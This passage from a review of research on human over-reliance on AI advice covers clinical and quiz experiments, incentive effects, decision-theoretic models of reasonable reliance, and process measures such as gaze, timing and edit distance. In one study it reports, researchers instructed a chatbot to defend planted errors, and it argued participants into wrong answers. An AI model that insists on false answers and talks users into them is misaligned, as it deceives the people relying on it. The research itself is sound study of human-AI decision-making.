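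The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where the doctor could see it, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of these (56.9%). Taken alone, this rate would overstate over-reliance, because doctors also made the same mistake as the assistant in 19 of the 47 consultations (40.4%) where its wrong suggestion was hidden from them.

Most of the apparent deference was therefore coincidence. After adjusting for differences between doctors and cases, Cusacovich and colleagues estimate that seeing the wrong suggestion raised the rate of matching errors by 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −3 to 37). They call this a possible sign of over-reliance, which seems fair. An effect that large would matter a lot in a clinic, but 98 consultations are too few to establish it.

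The assistant also did some good. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and after adjustment they included the correct one in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it. (The authors' affiliations include the company that makes the assistant, but they have published their data and code.)

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Most experiments on AI advice don't record whether people who are unsure of an answer decline to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) made this their main outcome in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. They chose details that people rarely write about online. The advice came from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which they picked because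 it got almost all of the questions wrong. Participants typed their answers and could always say that they didn't know.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could ask the model. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Marcoccia and colleagues repeated the experiment with recorded answers. This time the rates were 44% for people without AI and 3% for people with access to it.

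The three later experiments also measured accuracy and paid some participants according to their answers. The table lists each rate for people without AI first, then for people with it.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | "I don't know", without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
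| Study 3 | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Study 4 | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| Study 4 | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

In the unpaid groups in Study 3, people without AI declined 32 out of every 100 questions, got 28 right and got 40 wrong. People with AI declined two, got 11 right and got 87 wrong. Of the 47 additional wrong answers, 30 replaced an "I don't know" and 17 replaced a right answer. The 17 are more serious because people would have answered those questions correctly without the AI.

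People with AI were much more confident too. In Study 2, unpaid participants rated their confidence at an average of 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it, while their accuracy fell from 28% to 10%.

The loss of "I don't know" is an easy indicator to collect, because researchers don't need an answer key or a first answer from before the advice. But by itself it is a sign of reliance, not over-reliance, since anyone who has just been given a correct answer should stop saying that they don't know. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain the change, because the advice was nearly always wrong. This goes too far, as the participants had no way of knowing how bad the advice was. The fall in correct answers is better evidence of over-reliance. "I don't know" may well disappear to the same extent when the AI is usually right, but nobody has tested this, as Marcoccia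 and colleagues acknowledge.

The indicator also depends on how researchers ask. In Study 2, even people without AI seldom declined to answer, possibly because having to rate their confidence after each question encouraged them to guess. The coders also counted blank answers and random typing as "I don't know", so the totals probably include a few people who weren't trying.

In Study 4 the advice appeared automatically instead of on request, as it does in search engines that display AI summaries. This made little difference to how often people declined to answer. But the test was fairly weak, because unpaid participants in Study 3 had already asked for advice on an average of 5.27 of the six questions, so making it automatic changed what people saw on fewer than one question each.

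### Money, feedback and time pressure

If people accept wrong advice because checking is not worth the effort, paying them for right answers should make them accept it less often. Marcoccia and colleagues paid 10 cents for each right answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, and left pay unchanged for "I don't know". Answering was therefore worthwhile only for participants with at least an even chance of being right.

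Payment helped a little. In Study 3, people asked the AI for advice less often (4.53 times out of six, down from 5.27), answered more questions correctly and more often declined to answer. They were still far too willing to answer. Based on the averages in the table, a paid participant with AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for a paid participant without AI. The basic fee for taking part was only 30 pence.

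Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but found no sign of this in any of the three experiments. Payment raised the rate of "I don't know" answers by a few points whether or not people had AI, and the much larger effect of AI remained.

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, one group received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. Among people who opened the chat, the share who rejected wrong advice rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, and the share who followed right advice rose from 87.6% to 92.2%. On these figures, participants became much better at telling right advice from wrong (d′ rose from about 0.31 to 1.22) and only slightly more inclined to reject advice overall (c moved from about −1.0 to −0.8). Shaw and Nave introduced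 the money and the feedback together, so it is unclear which caused the improvement. Feedback seems more likely, because participants could learn from it that the chatbot made mistakes, and payment alone had a modest effect on Marcoccia and colleagues' participants.

As a baseline, each participant in this experiment answered one question without the chatbot. The comparison with that baseline is less encouraging.

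| Condition | Correct without chatbot | Correct with wrong advice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 30.7% | 11.7 points |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | 18.7 points |

Payment and feedback made everyone more accurate, but they helped more on the question without a chatbot than on the questions with wrong advice. The loss from wrong advice therefore did not shrink and may have grown, though the difference between 12 and 19 points could easily be chance because each person answered only one baseline question.

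In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the limit lowered accuracy by eight or nine percentage points whether the advice was right or wrong. But people with the limit accepted about the same share of wrong advice (72.3%) as people without it (74.6%).

Shaw and Nave nevertheless find in their pooled analysis that time pressure increased surrender. The results differ partly because the pooled analysis compares accepting the wrong answer with correcting it, and people under time pressure corrected only 6.2% of wrong answers, about 12 percentage points fewer than the others. More of them rejected the chatbot's answer but gave a different wrong one. It seems more accurate to say that time pressure made people worse at the questions than that it made them more deferential.

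### Expertise, training and presentation

Expertise gives some protection against wrong advice. In the mammogram experiment, when the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many images correctly as inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious an image was. The very experienced group had been practising for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). That group included only five radiologists, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

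Doctors trained in how AI fails can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

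Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning. Physicians who received error-free AI recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who received some faulty ones averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points for these scores and 18 points for the share of cases in which the physician's preferred diagnosis was correct.

These differences probably understate the effect of a faulty recommendation on someone who reads it. The faulty group's average appears to cover all six cases, only three of which had faulty recommendations. If that group did as well as the other on the three sound cases, the 14-point difference implies a loss of about 28 points on the three faulty ones. Some physicians also never looked at the recommendations. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT.

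However, the control group received good AI advice rather than none, so the trial has the same problem as the mammogram experiment. Part of the gap may come from good advice helping the control group, rather than faulty advice misleading the other group. As Sánchez points out, the trial also had no untrained group for comparison, so it doesn't show that the course was useless.

A more specific warning may work better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating of the recommendation, averaged across three other language models. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher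 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This result is promising for designers of such systems, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the physicians became more vigilant. The traffic light was itself AI advice about which recommendations to doubt. A physician who simply obeyed it would have improved as long as the three models were good at spotting the errors. Researchers could test whether the traffic light changed how carefully people checked by planting errors in it as well.

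The format of the advice may matter as much as any warning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, with either no AI or GPT-4's unaltered output in one of three formats. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw only its single best diagnosis gave the same wrong answer 25% to 31% of the time, and those who saw step-by-step reasoning did so 30% of the time. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses gave the wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. The result for lists is surprising because doctors make them to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early.

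The contrast between the formats is hard to interpret because GPT-4 produced a separate output for each one. It made five mistakes with the single diagnosis, four with the reasoning and seven with the list. The additional mistakes with the list may be ones that radiologists often make without AI. To rule this out, each figure needs to be compared with the rate at which radiologists without AI gave the same wrong diagnosis, as Cusacovich and colleagues did with their hidden assistant. The results for overall accuracy are easier to interpret because they are compared with the group that had no AI. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12 points, while the gains from the other two formats were small enough to be due to chance.

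It is also doubtful how much of this is specific to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to an AI system for some and to a human expert for others. The advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both groups. If that holds generally, studies of wrong AI advice largely measure how people respond to wrong advice from any source that seems competent.

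### Unusual error rates, chosen errors and low stakes

AI advice was wrong far more often in these experiments than it would be in a system that people rely on at work.

| Study | How often the AI was wrong | Origin of the errors | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of the last 40 images | Planted | Right advice |
| Shaw and Nave | About half of questions | Planted | No AI, and right advice |
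| Marcoccia and colleagues | Almost always | Questions chosen to make the model fail | No AI |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | 3 of 6 cases | Planted | Right advice |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 98 of 260 consultations | Natural, on difficult cases | The same AI, hidden from the doctor |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 4 to 7 of 20 cases | Natural | No AI |

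High error rates make the total harm look larger than it would be in practice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, right advice raised accuracy by 25 points and wrong advice lowered it by 14. If people went on behaving in the same way, access to the chatbot would raise their average accuracy as long as it was wrong less than about 64% of the time. (Whether it is reasonable to follow advice at a given error rate is a separate question.)

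Whether high error rates exaggerate people's willingness to follow a wrong answer is less clear. Frequent errors give people more chances to notice a problem, so experiments with high error rates could instead understate that willingness. Skitka's flight students, for example, had an aid that was nearly always right, and they followed most of its wrong instructions. Most of these experiments also gave people no feedback, so they could discover the error rate only by catching the errors themselves.

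The choice of errors is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a single figure for how often people accept wrong advice, because the rate depends on the errors as well as on the people. A plausible wrong answer about an obscure detail, such as the colour of an animated turtle, is much harder to reject than an absurd one. Shaw and Nave used the most tempting wrong answer to each question, so their figure of 80% is closer to a maximum than to a typical value. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment didn't see output from a real AI system, whose errors might be easier or harder to spot than the ones the researchers invented.

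The stakes were also low. No patient was waiting for a mammogram result, and each film question involved 10 cents. People would presumably be more careful if a mistake could hurt someone, and Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people made fewer commission errors when accountable for their accuracy. But real work also brings time pressure and long runs of correct advice, and participants in these experiments worked with the AI on a few dozen cases at most.

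## When is following the AI reasonable rather than biased?

Someone who accepts every output of an AI system has an over-reliance rate of 100%, however good the system is. Yet accepting everything can be the best strategy. Suppose the system is right 95% of the time, while a reviewer working alone is right 70% of the time and can't tell which outputs are wrong. The reviewer gets 95% of cases right by accepting everything, and would get fewer right by replacing outputs at random with their own answers.

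Shaw and Nave's participants accepted most of the wrong answers they got from a chatbot, yet Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically superior system may even be optimal. Raees and Papangelis object that a user who follows every suggestion from a highly accurate system is merely complying with it, which isn't appropriate reliance. That follows from their definition, but it doesn't show that the user should have acted differently.

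Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out a contradiction in how researchers interpret such results. In many experiments, people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed it more. But under the usual definitions, researchers find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests people should have followed it less. Mishra and colleagues' car buyers, for example, followed most of the wrong advice, yet they would have been more accurate if they had followed all the advice.

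### What a check is worth

One way to judge whether someone should have checked an output is to compare the cost of checking with the expected benefit. Checking pays when

chance the AI is wrong × chance the check catches the error × cost of the error > cost of the check

Checking is worth 0.05 × 0.6 × $1,000 = $30 per case if the AI is wrong 5% of the time, a check catches 60% of errors, and an error costs $1,000. A reviewer whose time costs $60 an hour should do a check that takes 20 minutes and skip one that takes 45. The table shows how the value of the same check changes with the stakes and the AI's accuracy.

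| AI wrong | Error costs $100 | Error costs $1,000 | Error costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | $12 | $120 | $1,200 |
| 5% | $3 | $30 | $300 |
| 1% | $0.60 | $6 | $60 |

These figures overstate the benefit of checking, because a reviewer will sometimes reject a correct output. If the reviewer rejects 2% of correct outputs and each mistaken rejection also costs $1,000, the loss is 0.95 × 0.02 × $1,000 = $19 per case, and the value of the check falls from $30 to $11. With an AI that is wrong only 1% of the time, the benefit is $6 and the loss is $19.80, so the check does harm even if it takes no time.

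When accepting a wrong output costs as much as rejecting a right one, a free check helps only if the share of wrong outputs it catches, divided by the share of right outputs it rejects, exceeds the ratio of right outputs to wrong ones. Here the first ratio is 30 (60% ÷ 2%). The second is 19 when the AI is wrong 5% of the time and 99 when it is wrong 1% of the time. An improvement in the AI can therefore make a reviewer's checks harmful even if the reviewer is as accurate as before. But if wrongly rejecting an output costs only $100, for example for an unnecessary second scan, the check is still worth about $4 at the 1% error rate.

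People seem to judge roughly whether an AI's output is worth checking. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. They said they checked less when the stakes were low, when time was short and when the system had done well so far.

### Effort, and who bears it

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, analyse a slightly different choice, between accepting the AI's answer and solving the problem independently. In their model, a rational person accepts the AI's answer when

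P(AI) ≥ P(human) − λ ÷ (γ + β)

P(AI) and P(human) are the chances that each is right, λ is the cost of the effort, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. If a right answer earns $50, a wrong one loses $50 and the effort costs $10, the last term is 0.1. Someone who would be right 90% of the time on their own should then accept the answer of any AI that is right at least 80% of the time.

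Holstein and colleagues call this over-reliance and attribute it to misaligned incentives. That description fits when a reviewer has to do the checking but a patient is harmed by any error. It fits less well when checking also affects other people, for example by using a doctor's time that another patient needs. Accepting a slightly less accurate answer may then be best overall.

They also tested whether payment could change people's behaviour. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images, and showed them the AI's answer and confidence. Participants could accept the answer or solve the image themselves. One group earned 6p for each right answer. The other two earned 3p, plus a bonus for right answers on images they had chosen to solve. For one of these groups, the bonus was 3p on every image. For the other, it was 6p, but only on images where the AI had low confidence.

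| Bonus for solving | AI's answer accepted directly | Accuracy | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| On every image | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Only when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

The bonus on every image reduced recorded reliance by about three-quarters, but accuracy hardly changed. One reason is that many participants chose to solve the image and then entered the AI's answer anyway. The rate of such answers was 45% in this group and 17% in the group without a bonus. Some of these participants had probably reached the same answer independently, but others said they did it for the money. Measuring reliance by counting clicks on an "accept" button would miss this behaviour.

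The targeted bonus worked better on images that humans classify more accurately than the AI, where it raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3%. But people also worked more slowly. Multiplying average accuracy by images completed gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person with the targeted bonus, compared with 16.3 without a bonus. Whether the targeted bonus improved performance depends on whether accuracy or output matters more.

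### Relying too much versus choosing badly

Guo and colleagues' framework separates two reasons why someone might do worse than they could have. They may follow the AI too often or too rarely, or they may follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases.

Clara, the hypothetical reviewer who judged 100 cases before and after seeing an AI's advice, shows how it works. She was right 62 times alone and the AI was right 80 times. They disagreed on 42 cases, of which the AI had 30 right and Clara had 12. The calculation has four steps:

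1. The rational baseline is the better of two simple policies, always following the human and always following the AI. Here it is 80.
2. The rational benchmark is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who sees each case and both answers, knows how reliable each is on cases of that kind, and picks one. Suppose that 12 of the disagreements concern blurred scans, on which Clara is right nine times, and the other 30 concern sharp scans, on which the AI is right 27 times. The ideal decision-maker follows Clara on blurred scans and the AI on sharp ones. That gives 36 right answers, plus 50 from cases where both were right, for a total of 86.
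3. The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which someone chooses the AI's answer. For the ideal decision-maker it is 30/42, or 71%. Anyone above that level over-relies, and anyone below it under-relies.
4. The last score needed is the best that an ideal decision-maker could do if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did. The gap between the benchmark and this score is the reliance loss. The gap between this score and the person's actual score is the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues divide both by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, which is 6 here.

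| | Ideal decision-maker | Clara | Someone who accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | 71% | 71% | 100% |
| Final score | 86 | 80 | 80 |
| Reliance loss | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Discrimination loss | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Traditional over-reliance rate | 55% | 70% | 100% |

Clara followed the AI exactly as often as she should have, but in the wrong cases. Teaching her to distrust it on blurred scans would help, but telling her to trust it less in general would not. The last row shows that even the ideal decision-maker accepts 11 of the 20 wrong outputs, because they have no better option in those cases. An over-reliance rate of zero is therefore not a sensible target here.

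When Guo and colleagues applied the framework to published experiments, they reached different conclusions from the original researchers. Bansal and colleagues had given people law-school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were, and suspected that explanations of the advice had failed to help because they made people over-rely on it. People did over-rely, but this accounted for very little of their loss in performance, most of which came from poor discrimination. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from consulting the participants as well. Guo and colleagues conclude that this experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI do better together.

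The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, as with written reviews. An ideal decision-maker fitted to the same data can look too good, because it has in effect been given the answers. Guo and colleagues use this upper estimate in their main figures, which probably exaggerates the room for improvement, though they report that their conclusions also hold with a more conservative estimate. The framework also ignores the effort of checking, which is central to Holstein and colleagues' model. A complete account of reasonable reliance would need to include both the benchmark and the effort of checking.

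Later research examines what information people failed to use. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that any definition of appropriate reliance must account for the limited information people have when they decide. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) calculate how much an ideal decision-maker who already knows the existing decisions would gain from another piece of information. In Clara's case, someone who already has her answer and the AI's could get six more answers right per 100 by also knowing whether a scan is blurred. *ComplLLM* (2026) extends the idea by training language models to find overlooked information in text.

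### Why better AI is harder to study

Over-reliance takes longer to measure when wrong outputs are rarer. Estimating the rate of over-reliance to within about ten percentage points can require nearly 100 wrong outputs. That means about 2,000 cases if the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and almost 10,000 if it is wrong 1% of the time.

People also miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, including searches of luggage and medical images. They note that making targets rarer can raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30–40%. Their analysis indicates that people become more inclined to answer that nothing is there, while their ability to distinguish targets stays about the same. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices.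 The average shift may be somewhat overstated, since smaller studies reported larger effects, and applying these results to errors in AI outputs is an extrapolation.

If nearly all of an AI's outputs are right, a sensible reviewer should want stronger evidence before rejecting one, so this shift is not obviously a bias. Over-reliance rates may therefore rise as AI improves, even among people who respond reasonably.

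Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), pooling people's judgements generally reduced misses, but not in one study when only 10% of cases were targets. In that condition, individuals missed more than half of the targets, so the majority usually missed them too. If three people each independently miss 55% of targets, their majority vote misses 57%.

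The right answer may also be hard to establish. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, that was right on 83% of very hard simulated cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with reference materials were right on 36%. Specialists would presumably have done better, but for these physicians following the system was a good policy. If their errors were unrelated to the system's, the system would be the correct one in about 90% of the cases where exactly one of the two was right.

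Researchers could score these cases because they already had a diagnosis. For new cases, they would usually ask a panel of experts, whose own mistakes can distort the results. If an AI is wrong on 20 of 1,000 cases and the panel is wrong on 50 others, they disagree on 70 cases, and the AI is right on 50 of those. Researchers who treat the panel as correct would conclude that a user who accepts those 50 right answers is over-relying on the AI. Researchers could use another AI to settle disagreements, but nobody will notice a mistake that both systems make.

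### When deference is still a mistake

High average accuracy doesn't excuse missing an error that was easy to catch. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who submitted a court brief with six case citations invented by a language model. Suppose that only one citation in 100 is invented, that looking it up always reveals this, and that filing an invented citation costs $5,000. Each look-up then saves $50 on average, for perhaps two minutes' work. Skitka's flight students are also hard to defend, because they could have checked the aid against reliable gauges by turning their attention from another task for a moment.

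The defence also assumes that people know they are taking a risk. Dissanayake and colleagues asked 36 programmers to complete tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the supplied tests didn't catch. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants failed to fix such a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. They might reasonably have decided that further checking wasn't worth the effort, but that would not justify such confidence.

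A calculation for a single case can understate the value of checking an AI's output, because deference can also affect later cases and other organisations. Shaw and Nave cite research on colonoscopy suggesting that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI may become worse at working without it. In the cost-benefit formula, this loss of skill reduces the chance that future checks will catch an error. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that losing a narrow skill to a reliable tool, such as mental arithmetic to a calculator, matters less than losing general judgement to a system that still makes mistakes. Many organisations may also use the same system, so one reviewer who notices a flaw could prevent the same error elsewhere.

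Finally, an organisation may want a person to take responsibility for a decision even if that person is no more accurate than the AI. A defendant, for instance, may be entitled to a judge's own assessment. If that is why the person is there, the AI's accuracy doesn't justify routinely accepting its output, because the organisation could get the same accuracy by using the AI alone.

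## What do checking, timing and gaze add to the final answer?

Process measures record what people do while making a decision: what they open, where they look, how long they take, what they change and how sure they feel. They can distinguish between people who give the same final answer. Suppose an AI system correctly judges a scan to be normal and two radiologists accept its verdict, one after comparing the scan with last year's and the other without opening it. Both score the same on every rate that researchers calculate from final answers, although only the first could have caught a mistake.

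Measures of checking, timing and gaze are especially useful when the AI is seldom wrong, because researchers can observe checking in every case. But checking matters only if it leads people to catch errors, and some of these measures reflect effort more than errors.

| Measure | What it records | Link with missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Information sampling | Share of the needed evidence that a person opens | Predicts some, but many people open everything and still miss the error |
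| Eye tracking | Where a person looks, and for how long | Weak so far, and closer to effort |
| Decision time | Seconds between the output and the decision | Unreliable by itself |
| Edit distance and pasting | How much of the AI's text a person changes | Unedited pasting goes with retained errors, partly by construction |
| Links opened and tests run | Use of outside evidence | Mixed |
| Confidence shift | Change in stated confidence after advice | Shows influence, not error |

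### Opening the evidence

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology measured checking with a simple fraction:

verification score = needed items opened ÷ all items needed to verify the output

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) applied it to 23 engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The display hid tank levels, gas flows and other readings until a student clicked on them, so the log recorded which readings each student opened. The researchers had worked out which readings a careful operator would need for each diagnosis.

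The aid's last diagnosis was wrong, and 74% of the students followed it. During the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, students who later caught the error opened an average of 89% of the needed readings, compared with 49% for those who missed it. How thoroughly students checked correct diagnoses therefore predicted who would catch a wrong one, but only six students caught it, so the size of the gap is uncertain. For omission errors, the number of readings students opened during quiet periods did not reliably distinguish those who noticed the first unannounced fault from those who didn't.

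The score depends on which readings the researcher thinks a careful user would open. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports a similar experiment with 56 students. Over time, the students opened fewer of the readings that were useful for checking a diagnosis, but they kept opening more than 90% of the strictly necessary ones. If a diagnosis has three necessary readings and three that are merely useful, someone who opens only the necessary ones scores 100% when only those count and 50% when all six count. Manzey and colleagues interpreted the students' change as more efficient checking, but a researcher who only scored them on all the useful readings would report growing complacency.

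When a fault was hard to verify, students also skipped necessary steps, particularly if they had the most highly automated aid. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, makes the related point that undue trust becomes more likely as verification gets more complex.

A larger problem is that people can open the evidence without taking it in. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, 18 students followed the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), investigated why. They stopped the simulation as soon as each of 88 students had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Eleven had accepted it:

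- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them but could not report them correctly. Three of these said that the nitrogen flow was normal, when it was far too low.
- One reported the contradictory readings correctly but had followed the aid anyway, and couldn't give a clear reason.

By contrast, only four of the 77 students who caught the error failed to recall all the readings they had checked. Anyone who notices a contradiction has good reason to remember it, so the comparison is slightly unfair. Still, across the three experiments, roughly 19 of the 46 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed. A complete check is therefore only modest evidence that a student caught the error, though an incomplete one is a useful warning sign.

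### Looking at the evidence

An eye tracker records fixations, when the gaze rests on one spot, and saccades, the jumps between them. Software assigns each fixation to a region of the screen. If someone looks at the raw evidence for 12 seconds and the AI's advice for 4, the evidence gets 75% of their looking time.

For medical images, researchers can also measure how much of the picture a reader covers. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of radiologists reading chest X-rays, found that computer-aided detection changed their coverage of the lungs and the time they spent on lesions. Coverage is relevant to omission errors because a reader who looks only at the areas the software marked can't find anything it missed elsewhere.

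Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, tracked the gaze of 54 people as they judged whether 12 factual claims were true, with supporting evidence on the screen. Each person saw four claims without AI advice, four with right advice and four with wrong advice. People made fewer fixations on the evidence when they had right advice than when they had none. They went back to the evidence more when the advice was wrong than when it was right. Wrong advice did not lower their accuracy. They judged 82% of claims correctly with wrong advice, 77% with right advice and 78% without any, and these differences could easily be chance.

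Sun and colleagues then trained models to predict from gaze whether a decision was correct. Most of the models were right about 79% of the time, which is no better than always predicting "correct", because about 79% of the decisions were correct. Sun and colleagues nevertheless describe this result as relatively reliable. A better test is the AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen correct decision a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and the models' AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.62. The models did a little better at predicting how much mental effort people reported, with AUCs from 0.51 to 0.69.

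This is weak evidence that gaze can reveal missed errors, though the experiment was not a strong test. If people misjudged 18% of the claims that came with wrong advice, they made only about 39 errors.

With chatbot answers, it also matters which part people read. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) recorded gaze and mouse movements and found that people give more attention to the beginning of an answer than to the rest. In longer answers, they spent more of their time near the beginning. Someone who spends thirty seconds on an answer may therefore barely look at a mistake in the last paragraph. Even looking at the right place may not be enough. Manzey and colleagues cite a flight-simulator study by Sarter and colleagues in which pilots looked at the indicator for the automation's current mode and still made errors about the mode.

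### Taking time

Decision time is the time between an output appearing and the person accepting or rejecting it. It is easy to record, so it appeals to employers who want to monitor reviewers, but it is easily misinterpreted. In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, students who had seen the aid fail at the start opened 97.4% of the necessary readings over the rest of a long session, compared with 92.0% for students who had not. Yet the two groups did not differ reliably in decision time.

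Users may accept an AI's answer quickly because they are experts or because they skipped checks. A radiologist who has already read the scan needs only a moment to see that the AI agrees, and an operator who has learned which readings matter can finish a proper check sooner. But in a study by Manzey and colleagues, students who used the most highly automated aid accepted diagnoses faster than those who used the other aids, although all the aids gave the same diagnoses. They were also the most likely to skip necessary steps on hard faults.

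Comparing a person's time on right and wrong outputs is more informative. In the same experiment, students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent much longer than usual on each reading once the readings contradicted the aid. Students who opened contradictory readings but missed the error did not slow down. Slowing down therefore seems to be a good sign that someone has noticed a problem. But it happens only as they notice the problem, so researchers can't use it to predict who will. They also need to know which outputs are wrong to make the comparison.

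Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* that slowness isn't proof of care either. They logged the clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting of 77 people who used a GPT-4 chatbot for three tasks: ranking items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising an article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted errors in the chatbot's answers and instructed it to defend them. They divided the logs into segments of 10 to 60 seconds, used a computer to group similar segments, and compared the groups with how much each person's final work reflected the errors.

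In the ranking task, nine people paused for a long time, then typed and deleted text in the chat window. This pattern appeared only in groups with high over-reliance. Some participants explained that they had doubted the ranking and argued about it with the chatbot, which was the source of the error. One wrote that "it convinced me".

The design of a study can also distort decision times. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment on language models' answers, participants couldn't move on until 20 seconds had passed. A recorded time of 22 seconds could mean that someone read carefully throughout or that they were waiting to move on.

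### Editing, pasting and following links

When an AI system drafts text or code, researchers can measure how much of it the user changes. One measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another, counted in characters or words. If an AI system writes "The dose is 50 mg daily" and the right dose is 5 mg, the user can correct it by deleting the zero, which is an edit distance of one character.

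| Final version | Changes | Edit distance in words | Divided by the draft's six words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dose is 50 mg daily | None | 0 | 0 |
| The dose is 5 mg daily | Replaces "50" with "5" | 1 | 0.17 |
| The daily dose is 50 mg | Deletes "daily" and inserts it earlier | 2 | 0.33 |

The user with the largest edit distance left the dangerous error in place. Someone who thoroughly checks a perfect draft has an edit distance of 0, the same as someone who never reads it. Edit distance therefore measures reliance on the AI's wording, and researchers have to check separately whether errors remain in the final answer.

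*Is That Clear?* used a measure that keeps more of this information. Participants reviewed 540 three-paragraph answers, 360 of which broke one of the task's requirements. They could accept the whole answer or select the paragraphs that needed changing, and the researchers coded the reasons for their requests. The reasons matter because someone can select the faulty paragraph simply out of dislike for its tone.

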